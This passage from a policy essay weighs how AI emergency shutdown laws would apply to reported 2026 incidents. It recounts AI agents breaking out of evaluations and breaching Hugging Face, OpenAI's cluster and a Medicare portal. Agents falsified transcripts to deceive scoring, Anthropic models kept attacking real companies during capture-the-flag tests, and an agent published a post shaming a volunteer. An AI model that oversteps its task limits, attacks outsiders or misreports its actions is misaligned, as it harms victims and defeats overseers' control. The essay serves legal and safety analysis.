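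Most of the conduct in the table occurred. The agents ignored the limits of their tasks, and they sometimes acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized. They spread into other companies' computers. They also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI's correction in early July failed almost at once. But OpenAI does not report that any agent resisted when the company began stopping the runs on 19 July. OpenAI had lost control in the sense that it didn't know what its agents were doing, but it could still switch them off.

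### Would the American trigger have applied?

Even if the AI Kill Switch Act had been in force that July, it apparently would not have covered OpenAI's research model, because the company did not offer the model to customers and earned nothing from selling it. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and they copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. But Sol was a 2026 model, so it would not have met the bill's threshold of $500 million in revenue in the previous year unless sales of earlier models count. Even if Sol did qualify, an order limited to Sol would have left the more dangerous research model running.

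The Secretary would then have to show that the agents pursued an unintended goal. OpenAI could argue that they pursued the right goal by the wrong means. In July it described them as acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", according to Fortune (2026). But in August it described their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks and reported that some had stopped working on their own tasks to gather access and information for the group. Lieu's examples also include altering safety restrictions and subverting monitoring, which are usually means to another end. The government would have the better argument, but the distinction between goals and means could take up most of a hearing.

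The item on concealment seems more likely to apply because the agents had falsified records of their actions. But it requires concealment from "a monitoring or shutdown mechanism", and OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning on these tests. The agents were trying to deceive the scoring system. A company could argue that a scoring system is not a monitoring mechanism, and that the agents had nothing else to hide from. If that argument succeeded, a developer would perversely be safer from an order because it had left its monitoring off.

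Timing would also have limited what an order could do. The Secretary could not have named OpenAI in an order on 16 July, when even Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. By 20 July, OpenAI had begun to stop the runs. An order then could still have required OpenAI to preserve the evidence and keep the model switched off until officials were satisfied with the repairs, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended a week earlier.

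### Does the testing exclusion cover harm to an outsider?

Even if the government won all of these arguments, the order might still fail because the bill excludes red-teaming and "other structured testing", and the attack started in a test. But the exclusion might not apply, since the attack hit a company that had not agreed to be tested.

OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers the whole episode, because ExploitGym gave the agents set tasks and scored them, and they attacked Hugging Face because they were trying to pass. The bill's wording helps this argument because it requires a controlled environment for red-teaming but doesn't define "other structured testing", which could therefore include tests outside a controlled environment.

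The government would reply that the incident occurred on Hugging Face's servers, which were not part of any test. Courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific term before it, so "other structured testing" could mean other tests that stay under control. The exclusion can protect developers who provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without protecting them when that behaviour reaches somebody else's computers. OpenAI's reading would also exclude an incident in which a model escaped from a test and killed 10 hospital patients, because the exclusion applies to all four items on Lieu's list.

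The government's reading is more sensible, and a court would probably prefer it. But the wording is ambiguous enough that a company could contest an order on this point alone. It is even less clear how the exclusion would apply to the break-in at OpenAI's own research cluster, where the agents had left the test environment but were still inside the company's systems.

### Anthropic's three breaches

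OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during these runs. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which they must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

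The three models reacted differently when they came across real systems:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognized in all four runs that the company was real, but it did not stop.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had considered that this would be wrong on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.
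- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic found "no evidence" that any model had pursued a goal of its own. The models were looking for the hidden information, as instructed, and their instructions did not limit where they could look. On these facts, Lieu's definition of loss of control probably would not apply even without the testing exclusion. A government lawyer could argue that nobody intended Opus to keep attacking a real company, but Anthropic would answer that in two of the four runs, the model had treated the company as part of the exercise.

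Anthropic has an obvious interest in describing the breaches as mainly an operational failure rather than a problem with its models. It published its findings before any outside review, although it was discussing one with METR. But even if its description is accurate, three organizations suffered break-ins. If a trigger depends on the model's goal, the government's power to act depends on what the model treated as real, which matters very little to the victims. Somani's definition fits the breaches somewhat better, because human oversight failed to constrain the models, though the consequences were not catastrophic.

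The testing exclusion would be hard to apply to these exercises. OpenAI's test environment was meant to be isolated, but the agents broke out of it. Anthropic's was connected to the internet from the start. If red-teaming requires an environment that is actually controlled, these exercises never qualified. If the developer only has to believe the environment is controlled, the exclusion would reward companies for not checking.

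These breaches also went unnoticed for much longer. The earliest dates from April, and Anthropic did not find it until 24 July, at least 12 weeks later. Anthropic notified the organizations on 27 July, and neither of the two it reached had noticed anything. Lieu's 15-day reporting period starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, so the April breach would not have had to be reported until August.

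### An ordinary fault can be an unintended goal

Lieu's definition is too narrow to cover Anthropic's breaches, but it does cover the customer-service system that handed out refunds. It would also cover a setting error. Suppose an engineer at Northlake enters the wrong setting in Osprey, the invented agent from the ports example, so that it minimizes electricity use instead of delays. Osprey leaves the cranes idle overnight. It is pursuing a goal nobody intended, although it has followed its settings exactly and the engineer can correct the mistake in a minute.

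Shaffer Shane and colleagues show how common borderline cases could be. They collected about 3.4 million posts published on the social media platform X between October 2025 and March 2026, and used AI models to look for evidence of scheming or related behaviour in screenshots and shared conversations. They found 698 separate incidents that scored at least five out of nine. Of these, 516 scored exactly five, which allows for partial evidence, doubtful credibility or behaviour of minor scope. None scored nine, and the researchers found no catastrophic case.

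In the only incident to score eight, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used piece of free software. When a volunteer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post shaming him. The agent's behaviour was alarming and harmed him, but dealing with it did not require a national emergency order.

The researchers counted 319 incidents in the last month of their study, or about ten a day. If a tenth of those involved systems covered by Lieu's bill and met its definition, the Secretary could have issued an order roughly once a day. The researchers instructed their scoring model to treat unclear cases as ordinary errors, but Lieu's bill has no such rule.

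These figures are an imperfect measure of the problem, because some screenshots may be fake and people probably became more willing to post about misbehaving AI as the subject attracted attention. Between the first and last months, incidents rose by a factor of 4.9 and all posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7, so greater attention probably explains only part of the increase. For someone drafting a trigger, the number of minor cases matters more than the trend.

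### A system that hides what it does

If a system successfully hides its conduct, the authority will not know to issue an order, however loss of control is defined. The falsified transcripts from the Hugging Face attack show that a system's own records can be false, so investigators also need records that the system cannot alter, such as network logs kept by another company. Hugging Face worked out much of what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events on its own systems, without access to OpenAI's.

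The item on concealment in Lieu's bill might also fail to cover a system that lies to an employee who asks what it has been doing, because an employee may not count as a "monitoring or shutdown mechanism". This matters because Shaffer Shane and colleagues found systems lying to users. The bill could refer instead to concealment from any person or system responsible for supervising the model.

That change would cover more dangerous cases, but also every chatbot that gives a false account of its own work. Concealment is better treated as evidence that a developer cannot rely on its controls than as a trigger by itself. If a model has hidden a dangerous capability but not used it, a trigger based on dangerous capability and inadequate safeguards would fit better.

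### Redrafting the trigger

One way to exclude trivial cases is to require a failed attempt to stop the system. *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, comes close to this. It defines loss of control as a model departing so far from its authorized limits that a human operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes". The misconfigured Osprey would not qualify, since the engineer could correct the setting.

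This test would often be met too late. The highest warning level in IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes ineffective corrective measures, harm at scale and limited options for containment. At that point, ordering the developer to stop the system may achieve nothing, and the government would have to turn to data centres or cloud providers. Somani and colleagues likewise warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

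A trigger that requires a failed attempt also cannot be met unless somebody has tried, so a developer that paid no attention to its models would never meet it. Anthropic did not try to stop its models between April and July because it did not know there was anything to stop. OpenAI's repair in early July did fail, but the company was repairing a damaged software service and did not understand that it was dealing with coordinated agents.

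Requiring an effect outside the test environment would work better. It would settle the argument about Hugging Face and cover all three of Anthropic's breaches, while leaving developers free to provoke bad behaviour inside a sealed test environment. The law should define that environment as the computers set aside for the test, not the company's premises, so that an attack on the developer's own network also counts. California's rule that deception is exempt only in a test designed to provoke it would be a useful addition, since ExploitGym tested whether agents could exploit software, not whether they would falsify their records.

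A trigger could combine these repairs and drop the word "goal" altogether:

> The Minister may order a developer to restrict or stop an AI system if the Minister has reasonable grounds to believe that:
>
> (a) the system has entered other computer systems without permission, or has interfered with an attempt to stop it;
>
> (b) this conduct happened outside a test, or extended beyond the computers set aside for the test; and
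>
> (c) the developer has not stopped the conduct, or has not shown that it can prevent it from happening again.

OpenAI's agents would have met these conditions by 9 July, when one of them broke into the application on Modal, two days before the attack on Hugging Face. After 20 July, OpenAI would have had to show that its new controls worked, which would have been difficult so soon after an earlier repair failed. Anthropic would have had a good case against an order because it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of a problem. The idle cranes and the insulting blog post would not meet the conditions.

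The clause would still have been useless on 9 July unless somebody had told the minister. A government could reduce the delay by requiring developers to search their records as soon as a victim reports an attack by an unidentified AI system. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, but Anthropic did not begin its review until a week later, after OpenAI had come forward. Once it started looking, it found all three breaches by the next day.

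## Should stolen model weights trigger an order?

Suppose a foreign intelligence agency breaks into Northlake's servers and copies Heron's weights. Northlake still has its own copy, and its customers notice nothing. If the minister orders Northlake to suspend Heron, the order cuts off those customers without affecting the agency's copy.

With the other triggers, the dangerous system usually runs on computers that its developer controls, so an order to the developer can stop it. A theft puts a copy beyond that control. Nobody can recall the copy, and the thief can make more. Northlake also can't refuse the thief's requests, watch for misuse or close an account.

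The thief also avoids the cost of training. RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the stolen model, the thief needs only enough computing power and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a model processes), so $10,000 would buy at least 1.5 billion words.

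### Known thefts and a different kind of copying

There is little public evidence of weight theft. RAND counted one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

At the end of September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to five American AI companies to ask about every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, by the Reuters reporter Alper, reports that few such thefts are known. But Congress probably has no reliable count, since Khanna had to ask the companies.

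Companies have reported much more distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic said in February 2026 that campaigns involving three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to TechRepublic's *White House Says China-Linked Actors Tried to ‘Steal American AI’*. In October, security researchers at Xint described a flaw at OpenAI that had let them move records of one model's reasoning to another model. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) explains that this could make distillation cheaper.

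American politicians often call distillation theft. The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act addresses copying through improper queries and could lead to sanctions on Chinese and Russian offenders, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

An emergency law should treat weight theft and distillation separately. A distiller has to keep sending requests to the developer, so the developer can end the copying by closing accounts, but that doesn't stop someone who already has the weights. If a trigger referred only to "theft of a model", a government could also use it against distillation. Distillation is common enough, with 24,000 fraudulent accounts at one company, that the government could claim an emergency almost all the time.

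### Who might steal the weights

RAND divides attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the resources behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale to study how companies can protect their research secrets.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Maximum budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur hacker | One person with some expertise, several days | $1,000 |
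| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal group or company insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months; an insider has fewer resources but better access | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed group | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million |
| OC5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

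A frontier model needs expensive chips to run, so attackers in the first two classes would probably have to rent them. An order telling cloud companies to refuse to run the model could therefore seriously hinder these attackers. A state in the top two classes probably has its own chips. Criminal groups are harder to predict because they could rent chips under a false name, sell the weights to a government or publish them.

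The attackers most capable of stealing a well-protected model are thus the ones an order can affect least. They include the leading cyber powers, which can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

This is a good argument for spending more effort on prevention. A separate RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries found that an effective system needs clear requirements, checks on compliance, enforcement and a capable institution in charge. Security rules apply before the weights are stolen, whereas an emergency order issued after the theft can only limit the damage.

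### Orders that could still help

| Order | Who would receive it | If the thief rents chips | If the thief owns chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the remaining copies | The developer and any company that stores the weights | Makes further theft harder, including theft of newer models | Same |
| Preserve evidence | The same companies | Helps investigators identify the thief and the stolen files | Same |
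| Warn likely targets | The developer | Gives targets time to prepare | Same |
| Refuse to run or share the model | Cloud and hosting companies | May stop the thief until it finds another supplier | Does not stop the thief, but may slow the spread of copies |
| Speed up defences | The developer and essential services | May fix flaws before the thief uses them | Same, and probably the most useful order |

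An order to secure the remaining copies has to cover more than the developer. China stole many of the designs for the F-35 fighter by starting with less secure companies in the project, according to the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. If Northlake's cloud provider or a contractor also holds Heron's weights, a thief can try there next.

Refusing to run the model is hard because a cloud company first has to recognize it. The company can compare a file's digital fingerprint with that of the stolen file, but the thief can change the fingerprint by altering a single weight. Comparing the weights themselves or testing how the model behaves would be more reliable, but the company would have to inspect its customers' private data and might block a legitimate model that resembles Heron. A cloud company in another country might also ignore the order.

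Hosting companies could be much more useful in the first few hours. A thief may copy the weights to a rented server before moving them somewhere safer. If investigators find that server before the thief collects the file, the hosting company could disconnect it. RAND expects frontier models to take up terabytes, which makes them easier to monitor than a stolen password. But sending two terabytes at one gigabit per second takes only about four and a half hours. A minister is unlikely to sign an order that quickly, so developers should block suspicious transfers automatically.

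When a thief has its own chips, defence matters most. Northlake could help power companies use Heron to find the flaws that the foreign agency will be looking for. Suspending Heron would take it away from the defenders while the attackers kept their copy. Hugging Face faced a similar problem after it was attacked in July. Safeguards on leading closed models blocked its investigation, so it turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A theft order should therefore leave the developer's service running unless the thief is using that service to reach the weights.

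### What the bills and laws say about theft

The AI Kill Switch Act allows an order when a system gains unauthorized access to its own weights, but not when a hacker copies them. The two cases differ because a system that obtains its own weights may be escaping human control. But either case could leave a copy running where the developer cannot stop it.

The Act would do little even if the thief later used Heron to kill 10 people. The deaths could count as a covered incident because Northlake did not intend them. But the Act lets the Secretary give orders only to the "covered entity at issue". The thief would be very unlikely to meet the Act's revenue threshold, so in practice only Northlake could receive the order. An order to Northlake would help preserve evidence, but shutting down its service would not stop the thief.

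*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers theft by people, but only if somebody is killed or injured as a result. If a spy stole Heron and nobody was hurt, Northlake would not have to report the theft under this part of the law. If the stolen copy hurt somebody a year later, Northlake might never find out that Heron was involved. New York's law has the same gap.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they protect "unreleased model weights" from transfer by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" presumably includes the weights of a model that customers can use but not download, since otherwise the rule would leave out most of the models that thieves already know are valuable. California can therefore find out how a company plans to prevent theft, but it may not hear about a theft until someone has been injured as a result.

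The British shutdown amendments would apply to even fewer thefts. They require an AI system to have caused or contributed to a network compromise, so the theft of Heron's weights would not meet the trigger if the hackers didn't use AI. If the hackers did use AI, the minister could shut down data centres or AI systems, but a shutdown would not recover the weights.

A theft trigger should apply as soon as someone copies the weights, even if no one has been injured. It also needs its own list of measures and of who can be ordered to take them, because adding "theft" to Lieu's list of covered incidents would give the Secretary a new reason to shut down Northlake but still no power over a cloud company.

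### Confirmed copying, suspicious transfers and intelligence

A law could require proof that someone copied the weights. This would avoid most false alarms, but the proof might arrive years after the theft. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

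A stolen model loses some value during such a delay. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. If that continued, a competitor could match the stolen model two years later with about an eighth of the computing power. But an intruder who had stayed hidden for two years might also have copied every newer model, so even very late proof would be a good reason to order the developer to secure its systems.

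An unexplained data transfer gives an earlier warning. Suppose Northlake notices that two terabytes left its network overnight for an address nobody recognizes. This might be theft or a badly configured backup. An order to save the logs, change the passwords and block the address would do little harm if the transfer turned out to be a backup. The minister would need better evidence before telling every cloud company to search for Heron, because those searches would be expensive and would intrude on innocent customers. The absence of a large transfer wouldn't prove that the weights were safe, because a thief could copy the same two terabytes over 100 days at 20 gigabytes a day.

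An intelligence report may be the only evidence of theft by a state. An agency might learn that a foreign laboratory is running Heron even though Northlake's logs show nothing unusual. The minister would have to consider how reliable the report was and whether an order would expose the source. If Northlake changed all its passwords the next morning, the thief might guess that someone had informed the government. The law should let the minister keep such an order secret for a limited time, but a judge should be able to see it.

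The trigger could cover all three kinds of evidence by requiring the minister to have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has copied the weights or is trying to. A suspicious transfer would be enough for an order to protect Northlake's systems. Before giving orders to cloud companies, the minister should have reasonable grounds to believe that a copy has left Northlake's systems.

### When equally capable models are already public

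Khanna warned that an advanced model stolen by a hostile group could endanger humanity, and that one stolen by China could wipe out the American lead in AI. Losing that lead could be a serious loss for the United States, but it is too broad a trigger for an emergency order because it would cover any commercially valuable model, even a harmless one. The trigger should require that the stolen model can cause grave harm.

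Tests with the safeguards switched off would be good evidence of whether a stolen model is dangerous. If someone steals a model before anybody has tested it, the law should treat it as dangerous until the developer shows otherwise. RAND suggests a similar default for deciding how well to protect potentially risky models that nobody has assessed.

RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public. If an open-weight model could attack power grids as well as Heron can, stealing Heron would add little to that danger. Telling cloud companies to refuse to run Heron would also do almost nothing, since the thief could download the open-weight model instead.

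It is hard to tell when two models are equally dangerous. According to CBS News, the Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight model Kimi K3 trails the best OpenAI and Anthropic models overall but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Even if true, this does not show that Kimi K3 can attack a power grid as well as those two models can. The comparison has to be about the particular danger that would justify the order.

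A government would also need to make that comparison before a theft, because it could lose days testing public models afterwards. *Policy Approaches*, by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, argues that monitoring open-weight models would give the government time to develop the staff and knowledge for a targeted response. However, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns in a joint report on Chinese models that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how these models behave.

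A theft trigger would also be inconsistent, because the minister could act if a spy took one copy of Heron but not if Northlake published the weights for everyone. Publication could easily be worse, since any criminal group could get a copy too. Supporters of open models answer that defenders would also get one. In July more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, signed a letter saying that open models "broaden defensive capability". This argument is reasonable for software flaws, which defenders can often repair once they find them, but much weaker for biological weapons, because making a vaccine takes far longer than downloading the weights.

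A government that would treat the theft of Heron's weights as an emergency should therefore be able to order Northlake not to publish them. The order would have to come before publication, and a trigger based on dangerous capability would suit it better than one based on theft.

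## Should a warning from an intelligence agency or a developer be enough?

In the Heron example, Northlake's warning on 9 March was the first sign that somebody meant to attack the grid, and it came three days before the blackout. Warnings can also cover dangers that nobody has designed a test for. But the source of a warning may be wrong or may have something to gain from an order. Whether a minister should act on a warning depends on what its source was in a position to know and whether anyone else can check it.

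### What intelligence agencies can find out

A developer sees an account and the requests that come from it. An intelligence agency may know who is behind the account and what they are planning, from intercepted messages or an informant among them.

Warnings of this kind often concern a single user. In spring 2026 Anthropic was giving selected organizations access to its Mythos model so that they could find flaws in their own software. US officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that it had quickly cut off a global telecoms company at the government's request. Other news reports named a company, which denied any link to China. Even if the suspicion was wrong, no other organization lost access. A power to order such a cutoff would be useful to a government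 when a developer refuses.

Intelligence agencies have an incentive to warn too often, because people blame them much more for missed attacks than for false alarms. Secrecy also makes their mistakes harder to find. The American claim in 2003 that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on one informant, who later admitted that he had made the story up.

An agency may also want to keep using the model it is supposed to assess. The June export controls on Anthropic could have disrupted some of the National Security Agency's own work with Mythos, according to Defense One (2026). Still, the agency had reportedly been pushing for emergency controls even before Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos.

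Outsiders usually hear too little about a warning to judge it. In June Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, relayed a claim by the NSA's director that Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* traces the story to The Economist and describes the event as a controlled test. Warner's remark left out what access the model had at the start and whether any security staff were trying to stop it. A minister would need to know both before treating the result as evidence of an emergency.

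The best way to check an intelligence warning is to separate its technical claims from those that depend on a secret source. Government testers and Northlake's engineers can check whether Heron can take over a grid controller without learning who the informant is. Only people with security clearance can examine the claim that a foreign group will do this on Friday, because it depends on the informant. The minister can have the technical claim tested before making an order and leave the other for a judge to review afterwards.

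### Secret evidence in court

In Britain, the Justice and Security Act 2013 lets the High Court hear part of a civil case without the company or its lawyers. The judge must be satisfied that open disclosure would damage national security and that a closed hearing is in the interests of the fair and effective administration of justice. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the secret evidence and argues for the company. After seeing it, the advocate normally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the company.

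This restriction would be particularly hard on AI companies. A log that seems to show Heron attacking a grid might actually record one of Northlake's routine tests, and the special advocate might not realize this. The engineer who ran the test would recognize it immediately, but would never see the log. A law on emergency orders should at least give the advocate a technical expert with security clearance.

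American judges can read classified records without showing them to the other side, and ordinary civil cases have no special advocate. *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) is the most useful precedent on what the government must tell a company about the evidence against it. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near Navy training airspace. President Obama, citing national security, ordered it to sell them. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled that Ralls had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence.

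The same court would hear challenges under the AI Kill Switch Act. In an emergency, it would probably let the government disclose the evidence after making the order rather than before. But the right to see unclassified evidence doesn't help a company much if an agency has classified nearly everything, and Lieu's bill doesn't address this. The Secretary must send Congress the determination behind an order, but the bill doesn't expressly entitle the company to see it. A company that has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration might have to guess what to argue. Every order should come with a written summary of the technical allegation, even if the source stays secret.

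Under Lieu's bill, the Secretary must consult the Director of National Intelligence before making an order, but a warning from the Director does not trigger one. If the Director learned that a foreign group would use Heron to attack the grid on Friday, the Secretary could not order Northlake to suspend the group's account until an incident had occurred.

### Why the US government suspended Fable 5

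When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, its letter to Anthropic did not give specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Until then the company had received only verbal evidence. Just Security noted that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis, although Bloomberg obtained and published the letter four days later.

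A warning from Amazon led to the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained access to Fable the next day.

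The government issued the order little more than a day after receiving the warning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, but the order covered only Anthropic's.

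Amazon's interests are hard to determine. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so the order could have cost it a great deal, but it also develops its own models. Since the NSA was reportedly already asking for emergency controls, Amazon's report may have prompted the order without being the only reason for it.

Most of the report's technical claims were easy to check. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and was apparently the only outside expert to have read the report, called the order misguided. She argued that the behaviour could not be meaningfully fixed and that trying would make the model worse at defence. Anthropic had shown her the report, but her conclusion is consistent with the company's later tests. Every model Anthropic tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw.

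The Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could have run that comparison over a weekend. According to Anthropic, the centre later tested Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

On the published evidence, the order was a false alarm, though the government may have had better evidence that it kept secret. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it was unclear what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it.

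The government also had a reasonable complaint. Officials had spent hours asking Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and they thought the company was dismissing their concerns. A power to restrict the disputed capability for two or three days, while testers compared Fable with other models, would have given them an option between a voluntary request and cutting off everyone's access.

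Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. A minister could use the scale to assess this kind of warning, provided that government testers, not the companies, do the scoring.

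### What a developer knows about its own model

A developer can see training results, internal tests and customers' requests long before anyone else, but it also has reasons to distort what it reports. It may lose its main product if it gives a warning, which is a reason to delay or play down bad news. It may also exaggerate, since calling a model dangerously capable advertises its abilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using "fear-mongering" to get regulations that would suit it.

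OpenAI gave an early warning about its Astra model. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. OpenAI based this on expert assessments and on internal tests from the previous few days. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The company also paused internal work on the model that did not meet its stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as "preliminary".

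The Astra case shows that a developer will sometimes give a warning before it is certain, and OpenAI's later tests supported the warning. But the August announcement included no test scores, and OpenAI itself decided whether its warning was correct and when its precautions were good enough. On 28 August, four days before it confirmed the rating, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. It said it had put new security requirements in place first, but it named no outside body that had approved the restart.

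An order to suspend Astra on 7 August would have achieved little, because customers did not have the model and OpenAI said it was already pausing the riskier work. An inspection would have been more useful, because officials could have checked whether the work had stopped and begun their own tests more than three weeks before the final rating. OpenAI promised to work with government agencies on testing, but without a legal power to inspect, the company could decide when the testing happened and how much officials saw.

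### The Medicare portal

By 12 August, five days after the Astra warning, OpenAI had also recorded a real intrusion by one of its agents. It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The agent was researching medical spending and had already failed to get non-public data from an Australian agency. It retrieved non-public data from the portal, read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company discovered the breach while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack.

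OpenAI then emailed a public address for cybersecurity tips at 2:42 a.m. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, noticed the email about a day and a half later. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

News of the breach reached the Prime Minister's office 92 days after it happened. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for up to 54 of those days and knew about it for at least 29 before emailing the government, which took the other nine to pass the message on. A duty to warn would have shortened only OpenAI's delay in sending the email. Finding the breach sooner would require a law that makes developers look for breaches, and passing the message on sooner would require a government emergency contact who is always on duty.

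Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

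OpenAI has since become faster at disclosing hacks. It told the New South Wales government about another one within 48 hours because it now monitors its tests in real time, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon also said the company would support mandatory disclosure.

OpenAI announced a possible danger overnight but took four weeks to report an actual break-in. Kwon's explanation may fully account for the difference, but the Astra announcement also advertised a powerful new product, while the Medicare email admitted a failure that could get OpenAI into legal trouble. Self-reports are least dependable when an event is confusing or embarrassing for the developer, and a real emergency would probably be both. A government should welcome a developer's warning but never assume a system is safe because its developer hasn't issued one.

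### What employees can add

If a company stays silent about a danger, its employees could still report it. They may know that a manager cut a test short or that somebody switched off the monitoring. With a confidential channel to the government, someone on the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' messages in late May might have raised the alarm before the attack on Hugging Face. They might equally have thought the messages too trivial to report.

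An employee often has incomplete information. Someone who has watched Heron attack a replica of a power grid may not know that another team has already fixed the safeguards. Some employees have grievances, and others sincerely consider any frontier model too dangerous. But fear is probably the bigger distortion, because it keeps employees silent. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees' vested shares at risk if they criticized the company.

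Officials can check a specific report from an employee without deciding whether the employee is trustworthy. An inspector can confirm or disprove "The results of the 4 March grid test are in this folder, and Heron succeeded seven times" within hours, but can do little with "Management is ignoring safety". A reporting channel should therefore ask for the dates, file names and names of colleagues that would help an inspector find the evidence, and it should accept anonymous reports.

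Lieu's bill would let the Secretary subpoena documents and testimony after a tip like this, but it would not protect the person who gave the tip. Lieu also co-sponsors the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which went to a House committee in May 2025. The committee had not begun debating and amending it by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against some employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found the problem might not qualify. An emergency law should protect anyone who works for the developer, including contractors.

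### What a warning should allow

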